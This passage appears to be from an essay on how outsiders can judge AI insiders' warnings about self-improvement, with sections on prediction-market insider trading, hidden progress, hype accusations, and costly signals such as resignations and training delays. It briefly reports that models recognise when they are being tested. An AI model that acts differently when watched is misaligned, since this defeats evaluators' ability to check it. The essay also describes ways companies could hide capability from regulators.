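Insiders can also use private knowledge to make money. In 2026 OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes WIRED's original report, says the company did not name the employee or describe the trades.

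Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related questions in 60 accounts. Thirteen accounts opened within 40 hours of the launch of OpenAI's web browser bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. The timing suggests inside knowledge but doesn't prove it, and no public evidence connects the fired employee to these bets.

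In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google employee over Polymarket trades that made $1.2 million, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). Google said the employee had taken confidential marketing material from a tool that all its staff could use.

These cases are poor evidence that insiders can forecast self-improvement. The OpenAI bets that Gizmodo describes were on matters such as release dates, which a company decides, and the Google employee apparently needed no special access to models.

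People who bet wrongly lose money, so a bet is more informative than a claim made with nothing at stake. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised his market for giving people a financial incentive to reveal what they know. But outsiders who see a price jump can't tell whether an insider or a rumour caused it. A trader could buy contracts that pay out if a company announces a breakthrough, spread a false story that one is coming, and sell at a profit before anyone finds out.

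### Hidden progress and the charge of hype

A company can also gain by making its progress look slower than it is. If its AI had begun to speed up research dramatically, the company might keep quiet to stop rivals from copying its methods or officials from intervening. It could do this without lying by publishing only its least impressive measures, defining a danger threshold so narrowly that no model crossed it, or keeping its best model for its own researchers.

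Understatement can also be unintentional. Even honest people who check only the bad news, as Anthropic did after its staff survey about Opus 4.6, will tend to end up with a reassuring result.

Successful concealment would leave little public evidence, so the absence of a proven case is only slightly reassuring. Outsiders could watch for indirect signs, such as a company devoting more and more computing power to internal work while its products barely improve, but a failing research programme would look much the same.

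Outsiders can also misuse secrecy, by treating an accusation of hype as a refutation of a warning. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 with better scores on a few benchmarks. He argued that for now people should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies say about themselves. He also quoted the commentator Mo Bitar, who compared Anthropic's launches to Apple's yearly iPhone releases, with "existential dread" as the product.

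An outsider who discounts a claim entirely gives it a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves their forecast unchanged. The fact that the speaker has something to sell does not justify a ratio below 1, because a motive to make a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. A company's motive also does not affect evidence from other people, such as AISI's tests.

The charge of hype can become as hard to refute as an insider's "if you knew what we know". A sceptic can call it marketing when a company withholds a model, then cite a later release as proof that the danger was never real. Sceptics can avoid this by naming in advance a test result that would change their minds. GPT-2 is also a poor reason to dismiss later warnings, because the fact that it did little harm by writing fake news is almost no evidence about the danger of a model that can break into computers.

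### Claims that are expensive to make

Outsiders have more reason to believe a claim if making it requires a sacrifice that a pretender would be unwilling to make. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a good example. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

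His decision makes it hard to dismiss the warning as marketing for Anthropic. He may have had other motives, such as fame, since his post received more than 115 million views. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, his former employer, but he had accused OpenAI as well, so his warning could have reduced the value of those shares.

Coxon had good access because he had spent three years doing research at the two companies, according to Huamani (2026), but he revealed little private evidence. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners. He also described models that recognise when they are being tested, which companies had already reported publicly. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, put the chance of AI killing everyone within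 a decade above 10 per cent and wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believe. His support makes Coxon's account of opinion inside the company more credible, but it adds no experimental result.

Outsiders should also remember how many people could have resigned. Suppose the leading companies employ 2,000 researchers, and that each year one in 500 would leave with a public warning even if self-improvement were nowhere near. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year would be

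1 − (499/500)^2000 ≈ 98 per cent.

Outsiders would learn little about self-improvement from a single resignation. They would learn more from a sudden rise in resignations, especially if the people who left had all worked on automated research.

Companies can make costly gestures too. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

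The delay could reduce Anthropic's sales and its lead. But outsiders can't see when training would otherwise have begun, so they can't rule out that a shortage of chips or data would have delayed it anyway. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic had filed to go public five weeks earlier, and a reputation for caution might appeal to some investors even if lost sales worried others.

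The pause in releases is even harder to interpret. It costs the company revenue, but a company that wanted to hide its progress would also pause releases, since its staff could keep using models that outsiders could not test.

Amodei also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This promise bears most directly on self-improvement. If a new model would make research 20 per cent faster, the company loses 2.8 days' work at the old pace by waiting. If the model would double the speed of research, the company loses 14 days' work. A company whose models hardly help with research therefore loses least by making this promise, and a company could make it without expecting self-improvement at all.

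A company's support for binding rules is a stronger signal if it backs a specific bill that would restrict it and has a real chance of passing. Calling for regulation in general requires almost no sacrifice. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote on X that tech companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

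Bores is a critic of the industry, and a company can have honest objections to a particular bill, such as the risk of leaks. OpenAI also says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. But audits would let outsiders check the kind of claim that Altman asked them to take on trust. If Bores is right about the lobbying, it should count against OpenAI's requests for trust. Even a company's support for an expensive rule can be ambiguous, because a large company may accept one that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

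A costly act is evidence that people are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Suppose 30 per cent of researchers would come to believe that self-improvement was near if it really was, and 20 per cent would believe it even if it wasn't. Suppose also that a believer has a 5 per cent chance of resigning in protest, compared with 0.1 per cent for everyone else. If outsiders pick one researcher in advance and that person resigns, the likelihood ratio is

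(0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.001) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 1.45.

This raises an outsider's forecast from 20 per cent to about 27. A greater sacrifice would barely change that figure, because even if the outsider were certain that the researcher was sincere, the ratio would be only 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. To justify a larger change, the outsider would need to know what the researcher had seen, or have reason to think that researchers' beliefs about self-improvement follow the evidence more closely than these numbers imply.
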